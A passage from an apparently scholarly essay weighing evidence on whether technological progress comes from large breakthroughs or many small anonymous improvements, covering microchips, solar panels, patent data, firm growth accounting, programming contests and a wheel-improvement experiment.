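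When the committees coloured an entry red, they were in effect publicly asking for an invention that nobody had made yet. If a chemist at a coatings company then found the answer, her work would be both anonymous and planned, because few people outside the company would ever hear her name and the industry had asked for the result years in advance and said when it wanted it.

Ellul might answer that the committees chose very little, since they mostly extended a curve that already existed. He would have a point about individual firms, none of which could slow the pace much. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes and compete on price, so a company that skipped a generation would have lost its customers to one that had not. But Lécuyer traces the pace to business strategy, describing Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell his companies' chips and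 beat other manufacturers.

### MacKenzie on trends that people expect

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a technology keeps improving along a particular path largely because people expect it to and invest accordingly. Economists often call such a path a "natural trajectory" and attribute it to the technology's own logic. In a passage that Mollick quotes, MacKenzie complained that scholars studied the effects of Moore's law but treated its causes as outside their field.

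Memory chips show how the expectation of steady improvement can help sustain it. For years the industry brought out a new generation with four times the capacity every two to three years. A manufacturer that expects its rivals to have the next generation ready in three years must order equipment and hire engineers now. Its rivals expect the same of it, so they do the same. Equipment makers see the orders coming and develop the machines. The chips then arrive roughly on time, which gives everybody more reason to trust the trend when planning the following generation.

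Moore came to a similar view. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". But this explanation works less well for the early years. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his forecast, yet the number of components had by then doubled about every year since 1959. According to Lécuyer, however, Moore was already using the law as a tool at Fairchild, which he left in 1968. Even if Lécuyer is right, one company's ambitions could hardly have set the pace for the whole industry before the roadmaps existed and the public knew of the law.

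Expectations alone cannot make a technology work. Moore and others in the industry counted on charge-coupled memories, but radiation made them unworkable. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* argues that physical constraints limit how fast engineers can learn to make components smaller, while consumer demand and public statements about how fast the business should move also influence the speed. On this view, MacKenzie's mechanism explains why progress was steady better than it explains why progress was possible. If each firm had aimed at a different date, the same improvements might have come irregularly.

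### Eighteen times as many researchers

The pace also cost more and more to keep up. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities, the number of researchers and what each of them achieves:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing what firms spend on research by the wage of a skilled worker. Chip density kept growing at about the same percentage rate from the early 1970s, but the number of researchers needed to double it rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the study, puts the decline at about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years. By simple proportion,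 the research staff of the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years to double chip density, which the larger staff did in two.

These figures are a problem for Ellul's law of geometric progression. Each doubling took more people than the last, even though engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips, which should make chips a promising case for the law. The curve stayed exponential only because companies kept adding researchers.

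Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to how Bloom and colleagues measure progress. After some 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. It is hardly surprising that this takes more people. If we count components added instead of percentage growth, each researcher now achieves almost two million times as much as before. Both calculations are correct, but Ellul claimed that progress was geometric, which means growth by a constant percentage, so the percentage measure is the fair one for his claim.

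He could still argue that the industry financed itself, because denser chips opened new markets and the revenue paid for more researchers. That loop existed, and it probably explains the 18-fold increase. But it depended on many decisions that could have gone differently, since customers had to want denser chips and directors had to put the proceeds into research instead of paying them out to shareholders.

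### What made solar panels cheaper

The cost of a solar module, the panel that buyers install, has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total capacity ever produced. As with the wartime aeroplanes, this experience curve cannot show what caused the fall. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to identify the causes by modelling the module. They studied the common crystalline silicon type, whose cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Manufacturers make it by slicing blocks of silicon into thin wafers, turning these into cells and mounting the cells behind glass.

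The model divides the cost of a module into silicon, other materials, and the costs of running a plant, such as labour, electricity and equipment. Dividing the total by the module's power gives the cost per watt:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) ÷ (power of the module × share of output that works)

A more efficient module produces more power from the same sunlight, so each cost in the brackets is spread over more watts. Many of these quantities changed at once and their effects multiply, so Kavlak and colleagues used logarithms, as in the brickworks example. For each of the three kinds of cost, they multiplied a typical level over the period by the logarithm of the change in question.

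From 1980 to 2001, for example, typical levels per watt were $3.48 for silicon, about $3.91 for other materials and about $4.94 for plant costs, a total of $12.33. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.486. Multiplying $12.33 by 0.486 gives about $6, which is 24 per cent of the $25 fall in cost. The table shows the results for every variable. The last row covers changes in plant costs that plant size does not explain, and a minus sign means that a change made modules more expensive.

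| What changed | 1980 to 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials per unit of area | down to about a seventh | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Price of silicon | $126 to $26 per kg | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon used per unit of area | down to about a sixth | 15% | 8% | 14% |
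| Wafer area | 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Plant size | 1 to 1,000 MW a year | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Share of output that works | 75% to 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other plant costs | | −5% | 4% | −4% |

No single change accounts for as much as a quarter of the fall in cost. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that the cost may have fallen so steadily because a pause in one variable mattered little while the others were changing. Several of the rows combine smaller steps. Efficiency rose through better anti-reflection coatings, rougher wafer surfaces that trap more light, and treatments that stop current from being lost at the cell's surface. Wafers thinned from 500 micrometres to 180, and manufacturers lost less silicon as sawdust.

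The last column understates the progress made after 2001 because it measures cost reductions in dollars. Costs fell by a factor of 7 before 2001 and by almost another factor of 4 afterwards, but the $25 saved in the first period makes up 89 per cent of the total fall. On a logarithmic scale, that period accounts for only about 60 per cent. Weighting the two periods this way raises the share of plant size from 11 to about 19 per cent, level with efficiency.

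Other assumptions matter even more. In 2006 Gregory Nemet attributed 46 per cent of the fall in solar panel costs from 1980 to 2001 to larger plants. Kavlak and colleagues, who developed his method further, put the share at 8 per cent. Nemet let all costs depend on plant size and left out the cost of materials other than silicon. Both studies rank efficiency among the main causes, so that finding is more reliable than any figure for plant size.

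### Research, scale and routine practice

Kavlak and colleagues then classified each change by the activity behind it. They counted an improvement as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it was small and came from repeating routine manufacturing. Savings from bigger plants or bulk purchases counted as economies of scale. Research and development accounted for 59 per cent of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012, scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent, with about 12 per cent left over. After 2001, scale contributed almost as much as research and development.

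These percentages depend on how Kavlak and colleagues classified each row of the table. They credited improvements in efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research, and improvements in the share of output that works to learning by doing, because better quality control and less handling of wafers seemed to come from everyday production. They split the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. They admit that routine practice may also have helped with wafer area and silicon use. If both were credited entirely to learning by doing, its share would rise to 33 per cent and that of research would fall to 33. Their own alternative classifications are less extreme and leave the ranking much the same.

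The 7 per cent covers only steps that were both small and a result of routine work, which is how Kavlak and colleagues defined learning by doing. A slightly better coating that a company's laboratory developed on purpose counts as research, so the figure does not measure the share of small improvements and is not good evidence against Ellul. The result is evidence against Arrow's model, because most of the saving came from people whose job was to look for savings.

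### Eighty-one innovations

In 2025 the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for the individual innovations behind changes in the cost of complete solar installations, not just modules. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) combined the group's cost model with a survey of the technical history. According to pv magazine, they identified 81 innovations since 1970, most of which originated outside the solar industry. Semiconductors and electronics were especially important sources. The innovations range from better materials to what the Santa Fe Institute calls "legal innovation".

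The group chose the 81 innovations from the literature and with the help of experts, and TaiyangNews' *MIT* (2025) reports that they did not intend the list to be complete. An innovation gets onto such a list only if somebody wrote about it or an expert remembers it, so the smallest and most anonymous steps are the most likely to be missing. Counting also gives every innovation the same weight. MIT News reports an earlier finding that "soft" technology, such as system design and supply chain management, contributed only 10 to 15 per cent of the fall in the cost of whole systems, and hardware contributed the rest.

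The result seems to contradict the 2018 study, which estimated that at most 23 per cent of the fall in module cost came from outside the solar industry. Part of the difference is that the 2018 study measured savings in dollars, while the other counted innovations. The outside share may also be higher than 23 per cent, because the estimate includes wafer area, the price of silicon and other plant costs but leaves out the amount of silicon used. Kavlak and colleagues credit some of the savings on silicon to sawing wafers with wire, and they say that wire-sawing equipment improved in other industries before solar manufacturers adopted it.

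Ellul could cite the 2025 findings to support his view that methods spread beyond their first purpose. But each method reached the solar industry because someone there saw a use for it and adapted it. Solar manufacturers also had a reason to look for such methods, because governments were paying people to buy solar panels.

### Public money

Governments funded research at national laboratories and universities, which helped make solar cells more efficient. They also created demand for solar panels. A feed-in tariff guarantees the owner of a solar installation a fixed price for its electricity, and a renewable portfolio standard requires electricity companies to get a certain share of their supply from renewable sources. Both policies gave manufacturers a reason to build larger plants and spend their own money on research.

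Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies of this second kind contributed about 60 per cent of the fall in module costs from 1980 to 2012. They add the contributions of scale, learning by doing and half of research to get this figure. They count half of research because private and public spending on it had been similar, and they assume that a private dollar reduced costs as much as a public one. If private research had achieved nothing, which they think unlikely, the policies would still account for roughly a third of the fall.

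On the other hand, the estimate treats all of the market's growth as a result of policy. Some buyers, such as those powering remote telephone masts, would have bought panels without a subsidy, and their purchases also helped manufacturers expand. So 60 per cent is probably too high for the effect of subsidies alone, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how many panels would have sold anyway. Either way, identifiable governments passed the laws, and a government that preferred another source of energy could have funded that instead.

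### Credit and intention

The public credits nobody for many of the improvements in microchips and solar panels. The best-known person in the history of the chip's steady growth is Gordon Moore, who forecast it, and few people outside the industry could name anyone who made the circuit lines thinner. Yet most of these improvements were assigned to someone. Chip suppliers worked to known targets in the industry's roadmap, and a solar company that raised the share of working cells from 75 towards 95 per cent had bought machines and hired inspectors to do it.

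The falling price of silicon is a better example of an improvement that nobody intended. Before 2000, solar manufacturers relied largely on the chip industry, buying wafers that were not pure enough for chips and borrowing its methods for growing and slicing silicon crystals. Chip engineers had developed these methods without solar power in mind, and the falling price of silicon accounted for 18 per cent of the reduction in module costs from 1980 to 2001. Nobody in the solar industry planned that gain, but the engineers who made it possible were following a plan for better chips.

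The supply of cast-off silicon was also limited. By about 2006 solar manufacturers needed more silicon than chipmakers did, and the price shot up. It fell only after silicon producers had built a great deal of new capacity, this time for solar customers.

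## A whole economy: breakthrough patents against everyday improvement

Historians and economists study engines, microchips and solar panels because these technologies kept improving for decades and left good records. Most products have done neither, so the mix of large and small steps in these cases may be unusual. Two sets of American records cover far more of the economy. Patents describe individual inventions but don't measure their effect on output. Payroll records cover almost every private business, but economists must infer innovation from changes in the number of jobs.

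### Breakthroughs in the wording of patents

Economists usually judge a patent's importance by counting the later patents that cite it. This works badly for older inventions, because the US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent of 1876 had ten citations by 2018, one fewer than a patent issued in 2002 to a five-year-old for a method of swinging on a swing.

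Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They looked for patents that differed from what came before and resembled what came after:

1. They gave each term in a patent a weight, which was high if the patent used the term often and few earlier patents had used it.
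2. They compared the weighted terms of pairs of patents and scored each pair from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions).
3. For each patent, they added up its similarity to patents filed in the five years before it and, separately, to those filed in the ten years after it.
4. They divided the later total by the earlier one.
5. They adjusted the result for the patent's year of issue, because language and the number of patents change over time, and called the top tenth of all patents breakthroughs.

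A phrase's weight depends on the date. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". If 380,000 patents came before it and nine of them contained the phrase, the rarity part of the weight is the natural logarithm of 380,000 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10.5. If 50,000 of 5 million patents contained the phrase by 1990, when General Motors patented an alternating-current ignition system, the figure would have fallen to 4.6. Kelly and colleagues apply the 1888 figure to both patents, so that Tesla's phrase does not lose weight because later patents adopted it.

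The division in step 4 separates pioneering patents from those that follow others. A patent with a total of 20 for the earlier years and 80 for the later years scores 4. A patent in a crowded field, with totals of 100 and 200, scores only 2, although more of the later patents resemble it.

As a check, Kelly and colleagues took about 250 patents from published lists of historic inventions. On average these ranked above 74 per cent of all patents by the text measure and above 54 per cent by citations, but the difference almost disappeared after adjusting for the year of issue. Some famous inventions also ranked low by the text measure, with pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

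By this measure, a patent counts as a breakthrough only if later patents resemble it. Elias Howe's sewing-machine patent of 1846 did not closely resemble any earlier patent, but sixteen patents for improvements to the sewing machine, all filed in the next five years, closely resembled it. The method therefore finds large steps that many people went on to refine, and would miss an equally original idea that nobody took up.

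### Productivity after a wave of breakthroughs

The number of breakthrough patents per person rose in three waves. The first, in the 1870s, included the telephone and electric light. The second, from 1920 to 1935, included plastics and other chemicals, and the third, which began in about 1985, included computing, genetics and telecommunications.

Kelly and colleagues then asked whether productivity grew faster after years with many breakthroughs. In data since 1948, a rise of one standard deviation in their index was followed, after some delay, by productivity growth about 0.5 percentage points a year faster. In older data, from 1889 to 1957, the difference was 1.5 to 2 points. They controlled for the total number of patents per person, so the result does not simply reflect more patenting. Half a point is large compared with productivity growth of 1.3 to 2.3 per cent a year in the decades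 after 1983.

This is good evidence that large steps matter, but it does not show how much growth came from large steps and how much from small ones, because the refinements that follow a breakthrough raise productivity in the same years. We would also expect the delay if the new machines needed a good deal of adjustment before they became worthwhile. With only three waves in the record, something else that happened at the same time could explain part of the link.

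### How unequal patents are

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the most valuable tenth of inventions took between 48 and 93 per cent of the returns, depending on the sample. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, a review of earlier research, reports that the top tenth of patents held 69, 56 and 47 per cent of the value in three countries.

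*The Value of European Patents* reports a large survey in which the average patent was worth more than 3 million euros, the median patent about a tenth of that, and the most common value was only a few thousand euros. The shape of the distribution can be worked out from these figures. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, tried several curves on the values that owners gave for German patents of 1977, and a log-normal curve fitted best. On such a curve the logarithms of the values form the familiar bell shape. If s is the standard deviation of those logarithms, then:

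average = median × e^(s²/2)

most common value = median × e^(−s²)

An average ten times the median means that e^(s²/2) is 10 and e^(s²) is 100. The most common value should then be a hundredth of the median, or about 3,000 euros, which agrees with the survey. On the same curve, the top 1 per cent of patents hold about 43 per cent of the total value, the top 5 per cent hold about 69 per cent, and the bottom half hold less than 2 per cent.

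These shares suggest that, among patents at least, Ellul's thousands of minor contributors together add very little. But the leading patents are too numerous to be the work of a few heroes. One per cent of nine million patents is 90,000, while Kelly and colleagues got only about 250 from published lists of historic inventions. The curve also has no gap separating ordinary inventions from great ones.

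Great inventors may not have been a separate class. *Schemes of Practical Utility*, a study of famous American inventors between 1790 and 1865, found that their patenting followed much the same pattern as that of ordinary patentees. Both groups clustered in southern New England and New York, where cheap transport gave them large markets.

The skew also means that a sponsor of research can choose a field to fund, such as batteries, but can hardly choose which projects will succeed. Scherer and Harhoff advise governments to support many projects and expect most of them to fail, and they warn that luck will not average out even over a large number. On the curve above, the total value of a hundred patents has a standard deviation about as large as its expected value.

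Patent value is a poor measure of technical progress. A patent can be valuable because it keeps competitors out, as Du Pont hoped with its thirteen applications for moistureproofing materials. Many important advances were never patented. The economist Adhami lists the polio vaccine, the World Wide Web and Linux, and notes that manufacturing produces 10 per cent of American output but 64 per cent of patents.

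Small refinements are probably the least likely improvements to be patented, since few firms would pay a lawyer to protect a better-placed clip. Counting them would add a huge number of tiny steps to the bottom of the distribution, making it look even more unequal. It would also add to total progress, so the share that came from the top patents would fall.

### The sixty-one inventions

Patents name their inventors, but a name does not show whether the inventor worked alone or for a company. Jewkes's survey, which found that individuals made more than half of major inventions, also appeared as a book, *The Sources of Invention* (1958), written with David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. It covers sixty-one inventions and credits individuals with air conditioning, the automatic transmission and Bakelite, among others. The Bakelite patent also counts as a breakthrough by the text measure. The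 libertarian economist Murray Rothbard used the survey's result in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* to argue that small inventors still mattered and that government need not lead scientific research.

The list supports a weaker claim than that. It leaves out atomic energy, the obvious example of an invention that required a government and a very large organisation. Jewkes and his co-authors also chose which inventions to list and whom to count as independent, and they included university researchers who had salaries and laboratories. If the majority was narrow, reclassifying a handful of cases would reverse it.

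A single figure for half a century also hides any change during that period. In oil refining, for example, company laboratories had largely taken over from independent inventors by the 1940s. A 1927 New York Times editorial already suggested that teams of company scientists had replaced the inventor in a garret. *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D* argues that independents never disappeared, citing Chester Carlson, who invented the photocopying process behind Xerox, and Samuel Ruben, whose batteries became Duracell. These examples show that large laboratories did not take over invention completely, but they don't show how much of it independents still did.

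### Growth inferred from jobs

Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, used Census Bureau records of employment at private nonfarm businesses to estimate the sources of American productivity growth from 1983 to 2013, without looking at any inventions. In their model a firm can improve a product it already sells, add a new kind of product, or displace a rival by making a better version of the rival's product, which economists call creative destruction.

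Each of these affects jobs differently. Suppose a town has a bakery with ten staff. If the baker improves her bread, she wins a few customers and hires two more people. If a better bakery opens opposite and takes all her trade, ten jobs disappear at one firm and ten or more appear at another. If somebody opens the town's first Thai restaurant, the town gains a firm and jobs without a matching loss. Many small changes in staff therefore suggest that firms are improving their own products, while many large ones suggest that competitors are displacing them.

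In the records, about a third of new jobs came from firms that grew less than threefold in five years, far more than displacement alone would produce. But too many firms closed or shrank sharply for improvement of existing products to be the only source of growth. Garcia-Macia and colleagues simulated economies until one produced figures close to the real ones.

In the version that best fitted 1983 to 1993, the owner improved 69 per cent of products in each five-year period and a rival improved the other 31 per cent. The average improvement was 7.5 per cent, and in the model a product that much better employs about 24.4 per cent more people. New products equal to 11.8 per cent of the existing number arrived in each period, at 31 per cent of the average quality. Multiplying how often each thing happened by how much it added gives:

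own improvements: 0.691 × 0.244 = 0.169

displacement: 0.309 × 0.244 = 0.075

new products: 0.118 × 0.31 = 0.037

These come to about 60, 27 and 13 per cent of the total, within a percentage point of the published shares. The figure 0.244 appears twice because Garcia-Macia and colleagues assumed that the average step is the same size whether a firm displaces a rival or improves its own product. The split between the two therefore measures how often each happened and cannot show that one involves larger steps.

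Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, dropped that assumption. They treated each plant as a separate product, so they could observe products appearing and disappearing. The table compares their estimate with the earlier ones. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Estimate | Own improvements | Displacement | New products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues, 1983–1993 | 59% | 28% | 13% |
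| Same, 1993–2003 | 64% | 28% | 9% |
| Same, 2003–2013 | 73% | 23% | 5% |
| 2003–2013, job changes over one year instead of five | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| 2003–2013, adjusted with factory productivity data | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Klenow and Li, 1982–2013 | 60% | 13% | 27% |

Firms' improvements to their own products account for more than half of growth in every row but one. That row is adjusted for productivity, which is a closer measure of technical progress than employment. A factory that doubles its efficiency may not hire staff in proportion, so job records can understate a big advance. But Garcia-Macia and colleagues had productivity data only for manufacturing and had to apply the adjustment to the whole economy, so the 41 per cent is less certain than it looks.

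An improvement to a firm's own product can be a large step. Klenow and Li's examples include successive generations of the iPhone, and Intel's finned transistors would count too. Creative destruction can likewise be small, as when a café displaces its neighbour with slightly better coffee. The shares measure whose product changed, not how much it improved, so they support Ellul less strongly than 60 or 70 per cent suggests.

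The job records also do not show who had the idea. Du Pont built its rayon and cellophane businesses on French technology, but payroll records would show only Du Pont's growth. Estimates differ on which firms made the improvements. Garcia-Macia and colleagues credit firms at least five years old with 68 to 79 per cent of growth, depending on the decade. Klenow and Li credit almost half of growth to firms up to five years old, which employed less than a fifth of workers, and only 11 per cent to firms with 5,000 workers or more. The second estimate gives little support to Schumpeter's expectation that very large firms would make progress routine.

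### Products that arrive in bursts

French statistics allow a more direct test, because manufacturers there report their revenue for each of about 4,500 types of product. *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts* (Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026) followed these firms from 2010 to 2019. In an average year, about three quarters of firms added no product, and 5 per cent of firms accounted for 76 per cent of all new products.

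One idea could lead to many products. Laboratoire Science & Nature, a French cosmetics maker, sold only a handful of products for decades. In the mid-2010s it found a way to use mineral-rich seawater in skincare, and was soon selling deodorants, body lotions and make-up removers based on it. Such bursts of new products would be extremely unlikely under the usual models of creative destruction, in which firms add products one at a time. Berlingieri and colleagues found that neither mergers nor changes in how firms classified their products explained the bursts.

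Most of the average growth still came from products that firms already made. Over five years, revenue rose by 2.7 per cent on average. New products added 9.4 percentage points and discontinued ones took away 8.6, while products that firms kept making added 2.0. But gaining and losing products explained 88 per cent of the variation in five-year growth between firms.

The 2.0 points include some after-effects of earlier bursts. Berlingieri and colleagues found that a product's revenue grows fastest in its first few years and then slows. A lotion launched a year before the five years begin counts as a continuing product, though its growth may still come more from the original idea than from anything the firm has done to it since.

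## Programming contests and a rolling wheel: improvement watched in experiments

Payroll and revenue records show which firms grew but leave out most of the attempts that failed. In a contest or a laboratory, researchers can record every attempt and see which earlier one it built on. They have done this with a series of programming contests and a wheel rolling down a track. Both closely resemble the process Ellul described, in which many people each make a minor change to something they did not design.

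### Contests with open code

From 1998 to 2012 the software company MathWorks ran week-long programming contests online. Entrants wrote programs to solve a puzzle that was too large for any program to solve exactly in the time available, which left room for better and better approximations. Once the organisers' computer had scored an entry, its code, score and author's username became public. Anybody could copy the program, change a line and enter the result.

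*In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2016) describes the programming contests that Gulley helped to run at MathWorks as a way of exploring why people would share good ideas with rivals who could use them to win. MathWorks made publication a condition of entry, whereas the Cornish mine captains had published their results by choice. The prizes were things like T-shirts, so people competed mainly for reputation.

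Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed 19 contests with 47,967 entries. The contests averaged 120 participants, and the smallest had 63. The score combined how well a program solved the puzzle, how fast it ran and how simple its code was. By the end of a contest, the best program scored on average 40 times better than the first entry, but only about 6 per cent of entries took the lead.

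### Tweaks and leaps

To find out how large the steps were, Miu and colleagues compared each entry with the program that was leading at the time:

similarity = 2 × lines in common ÷ total lines in both programs

Two programs of 100 lines each that share 95 lines have a similarity of 0.95. If they share 5 lines, it is 0.05. The improvements were either tweaks, which were very similar to the leading entry, or leaps, which had little in common with it. In one analysis, Miu and colleagues compared entries with a similarity above 0.9 to those below 0.1. The table gives their main results, with gains scaled so that different contests can be compared.

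| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio among all entries | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Ratio among entries that took the lead | 16 | 1 |
| Average gain of an entry that took the lead | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |

A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. If the overall success rate of 6 per cent holds for the two groups combined, about 8 per cent of tweaks and just over 1 per cent of leaps succeeded. But a successful leap gained eleven times as much as a successful tweak. Sixteen successful tweaks gaining 0.0003 each add up to 0.0048, compared with 0.0033 for the one successful leap, so tweaks account for roughly 59 per cent of the progress and leaps for 41 per cent.

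That is not far from the even split in the steam engine's duty, but the figure is rough. The gains varied enormously around their averages, and the share is calculated by adding and subtracting scores, not their logarithms. Miu and colleagues also left out the first two days of the 13 later contests, when MathWorks kept all code secret, although entrants must have worked out many of their basic approaches then.

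Counting lines is also an imperfect way to measure the size of an idea. A brilliant shortcut that changed only one line would count as a tweak. Copying the leader's method but renaming all the variables would count as a leap, because two lines are treated as the same only if their characters match.

When a very different program took the lead, other entrants stopped working on the old leader and began to tweak the new one. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the leader at the time. In a 2007 contest based on peg solitaire, entrants worked through three families of programs, refining each before moving on to the next. In a 2009 contest, they went back to a family they had abandoned. This supports Mokyr's view that a large step gives people something new to improve in small steps.

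The leaps also depended on the small steps. A leap that took the lead contained lines first seen in about 36 earlier entries. It also copied directly from three recent entries on average, compared with two for a successful tweak, which Miu and colleagues take as a sign that leaps often put old code to a new use. This is close to Ellul's 1954 description of the inventor, who assembles accumulated details and adds something that transforms them. The contests are the best evidence so far for that claim, although a program can contain old lines it doesn't need.

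Miu and colleagues also see a danger in so much copying. A new approach usually starts out worse than a program that dozens of people have already refined, so entrants tended to ignore it. They may have spent the rest of the week perfecting a kind of program that was not the best available, and the code in the contests became less varied over time.

### Who improved the programs

Successful entries contained lines first written by an average of 19 people, though only one person won the prize, a T-shirt. Contributors were anonymous, since entries showed only a username chosen by the author. But most people kept the same username because they cared about their reputation, so other entrants could see whose work they were copying.

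*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) examined the behavior of the 1,964 people who entered the 19 contests. It found that most of the progress came from people it calls pragmatists, who copied, explored and took risks as the situation required, rather than from habitual copiers or pure innovators.

In her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Human Culture* (2017), Miu also found that more successful entrants explored more and had more influence on later entries. Some of that influence may have come from their reputations, because people tend to copy known winners. The contests cannot show whether someone else would soon have found the same improvements, as Ellul's claim about replaceable technicians requires. In Miu's follow-up experiment, larger groups accumulated more improvement than smaller ones,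 which suggests that group size matters, but the smaller groups were less inclined to settle on a single approach.

### A wheel that nobody understood

The contest entrants were programmers who could read the code they changed. A laboratory experiment with a wheel tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it. Derex and colleagues ran the first version in Lille, France, according to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024).

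The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. It rolled down a sloping one-metre track. Each participant had five tries at making it go faster, choosing the positions on a computer while the experimenter moved the weights. The participant's last two arrangements and their speeds then went to the next person in a chain of five. There were 14 chains, and people earned money both for their own wheels and for the next person's.

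Two things determine how fast the wheel rolls. It turns more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when it is heavier on the upper side facing down the slope. Moving a weight outwards can improve the start but makes the wheel harder to turn, so the best design is a compromise. After their five tries, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

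The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, an increase of 18 per cent. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so the chains closed nearly three quarters of the gap. But the first and fifth people both scored about 4.5 out of 10 on the test, when guessing would give 3.3.

In a second set of 14 chains, each participant also wrote down a theory of why some wheels were faster and passed it on. These wheels improved at about the same rate as the others. Most useful theories covered only one of the two factors. People who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle built compact, balanced wheels and so learned little about the advantage of an unbalanced one.

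This strongly supports Ellul's remark that people can contribute improvements without intelligence or education, at least for a device with four movable parts and a stopwatch to time it. But the participants tended from the beginning to put the weights in sensible places, and they kept their tries close to arrangements that worked, so their choices were not random.

### The dispute over understanding

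Other researchers have repeated the experiment and disagree about the test of understanding. In a partial replication at Lyon, Osiurak and colleagues concluded that the ability to reason about physical objects was important to the improvement. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role*, a separate study of how people learn from others' failures, leaves the question open.

Högberg and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster. The written theories also improved over the first four people in a chain, and better theories went with faster wheels. The fifth person's theories were worse, probably because those participants knew that nobody would read them. Scores on the test of paired wheels were not related to wheel speed or to the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because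 participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

The Gothenburg results do not refute the original finding, though the objection is reasonable. All 18 chains passed on written theories, so a participant could have improved or copied the previous person's theory without learning much from the wheel. None inherited only the wheels, the condition in which Derex and colleagues had found the clearest gap between performance and understanding. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, accepts that a technique can improve over generations if people copy the successful versions, even when they do not know why these work.

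Understanding may matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works will struggle to adapt it if materials run out or the task changes. The wheel experiment kept the track, weights and goal the same throughout, so it could not test this. The Cornish engineers had doubled the duty of their engines without a theory of heat, but they too had pumped water from the same kind of mine for decades.

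Högberg and colleagues add that the participants were ruling out poor positions for the weights, not inventing anything. They could not add a fifth spoke or replace the wheel with a sledge. The experiment therefore shows what small steps can do within a fixed design, but not where new designs come from.

### Muth's random search

If people can improve a device they do not understand by trying things and keeping what works, a mathematical model of improvement should not need to include understanding. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, used such a model to explain the experience curve, assuming that workers search at random among a fixed set of possible methods.

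In the simplest case, one step in a factory could cost anything between £0 and £100, with every cost equally likely. Each trial draws a new cost at random, and the factory keeps the cheapest method it has found. The expected cost after t trials follows in three steps:

1. Mark the costs of the t trials as points on a line from £0 to £100. They divide the line into t + 1 gaps.
2. Because the points fall at random, every gap has the same average length, which is £100 ÷ (t + 1).
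3. The cheapest method found so far lies at the end of the first gap, so its expected cost is also £100 ÷ (t + 1).

The factory can expect to pay £50 after one trial, £25 after three, £10 after nine and £1 after 99. After the first few trials, doubling their number roughly halves the cost.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explain why the curve has this shape. When the cost is £10, one trial in ten finds something cheaper, and a success halves the cost on average. At £1, a success still halves the cost on average, but only one trial in a hundred succeeds. Each improvement therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage on average, but takes about twice as many trials to find as the one before.

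Halving the cost with every doubling is much faster progress than the 20 per cent that Wright found for aeroplanes. Cheap methods are presumably rarer than the example assumes. Write the cost as a fraction c of the maximum, and suppose that the chance of a trial getting below c is c^γ, where a higher γ makes cheap methods harder to find. After t trials, the best cost will be close to the level that one trial in t can reach:

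t × c^γ = 1, so c = t^(−1/γ)

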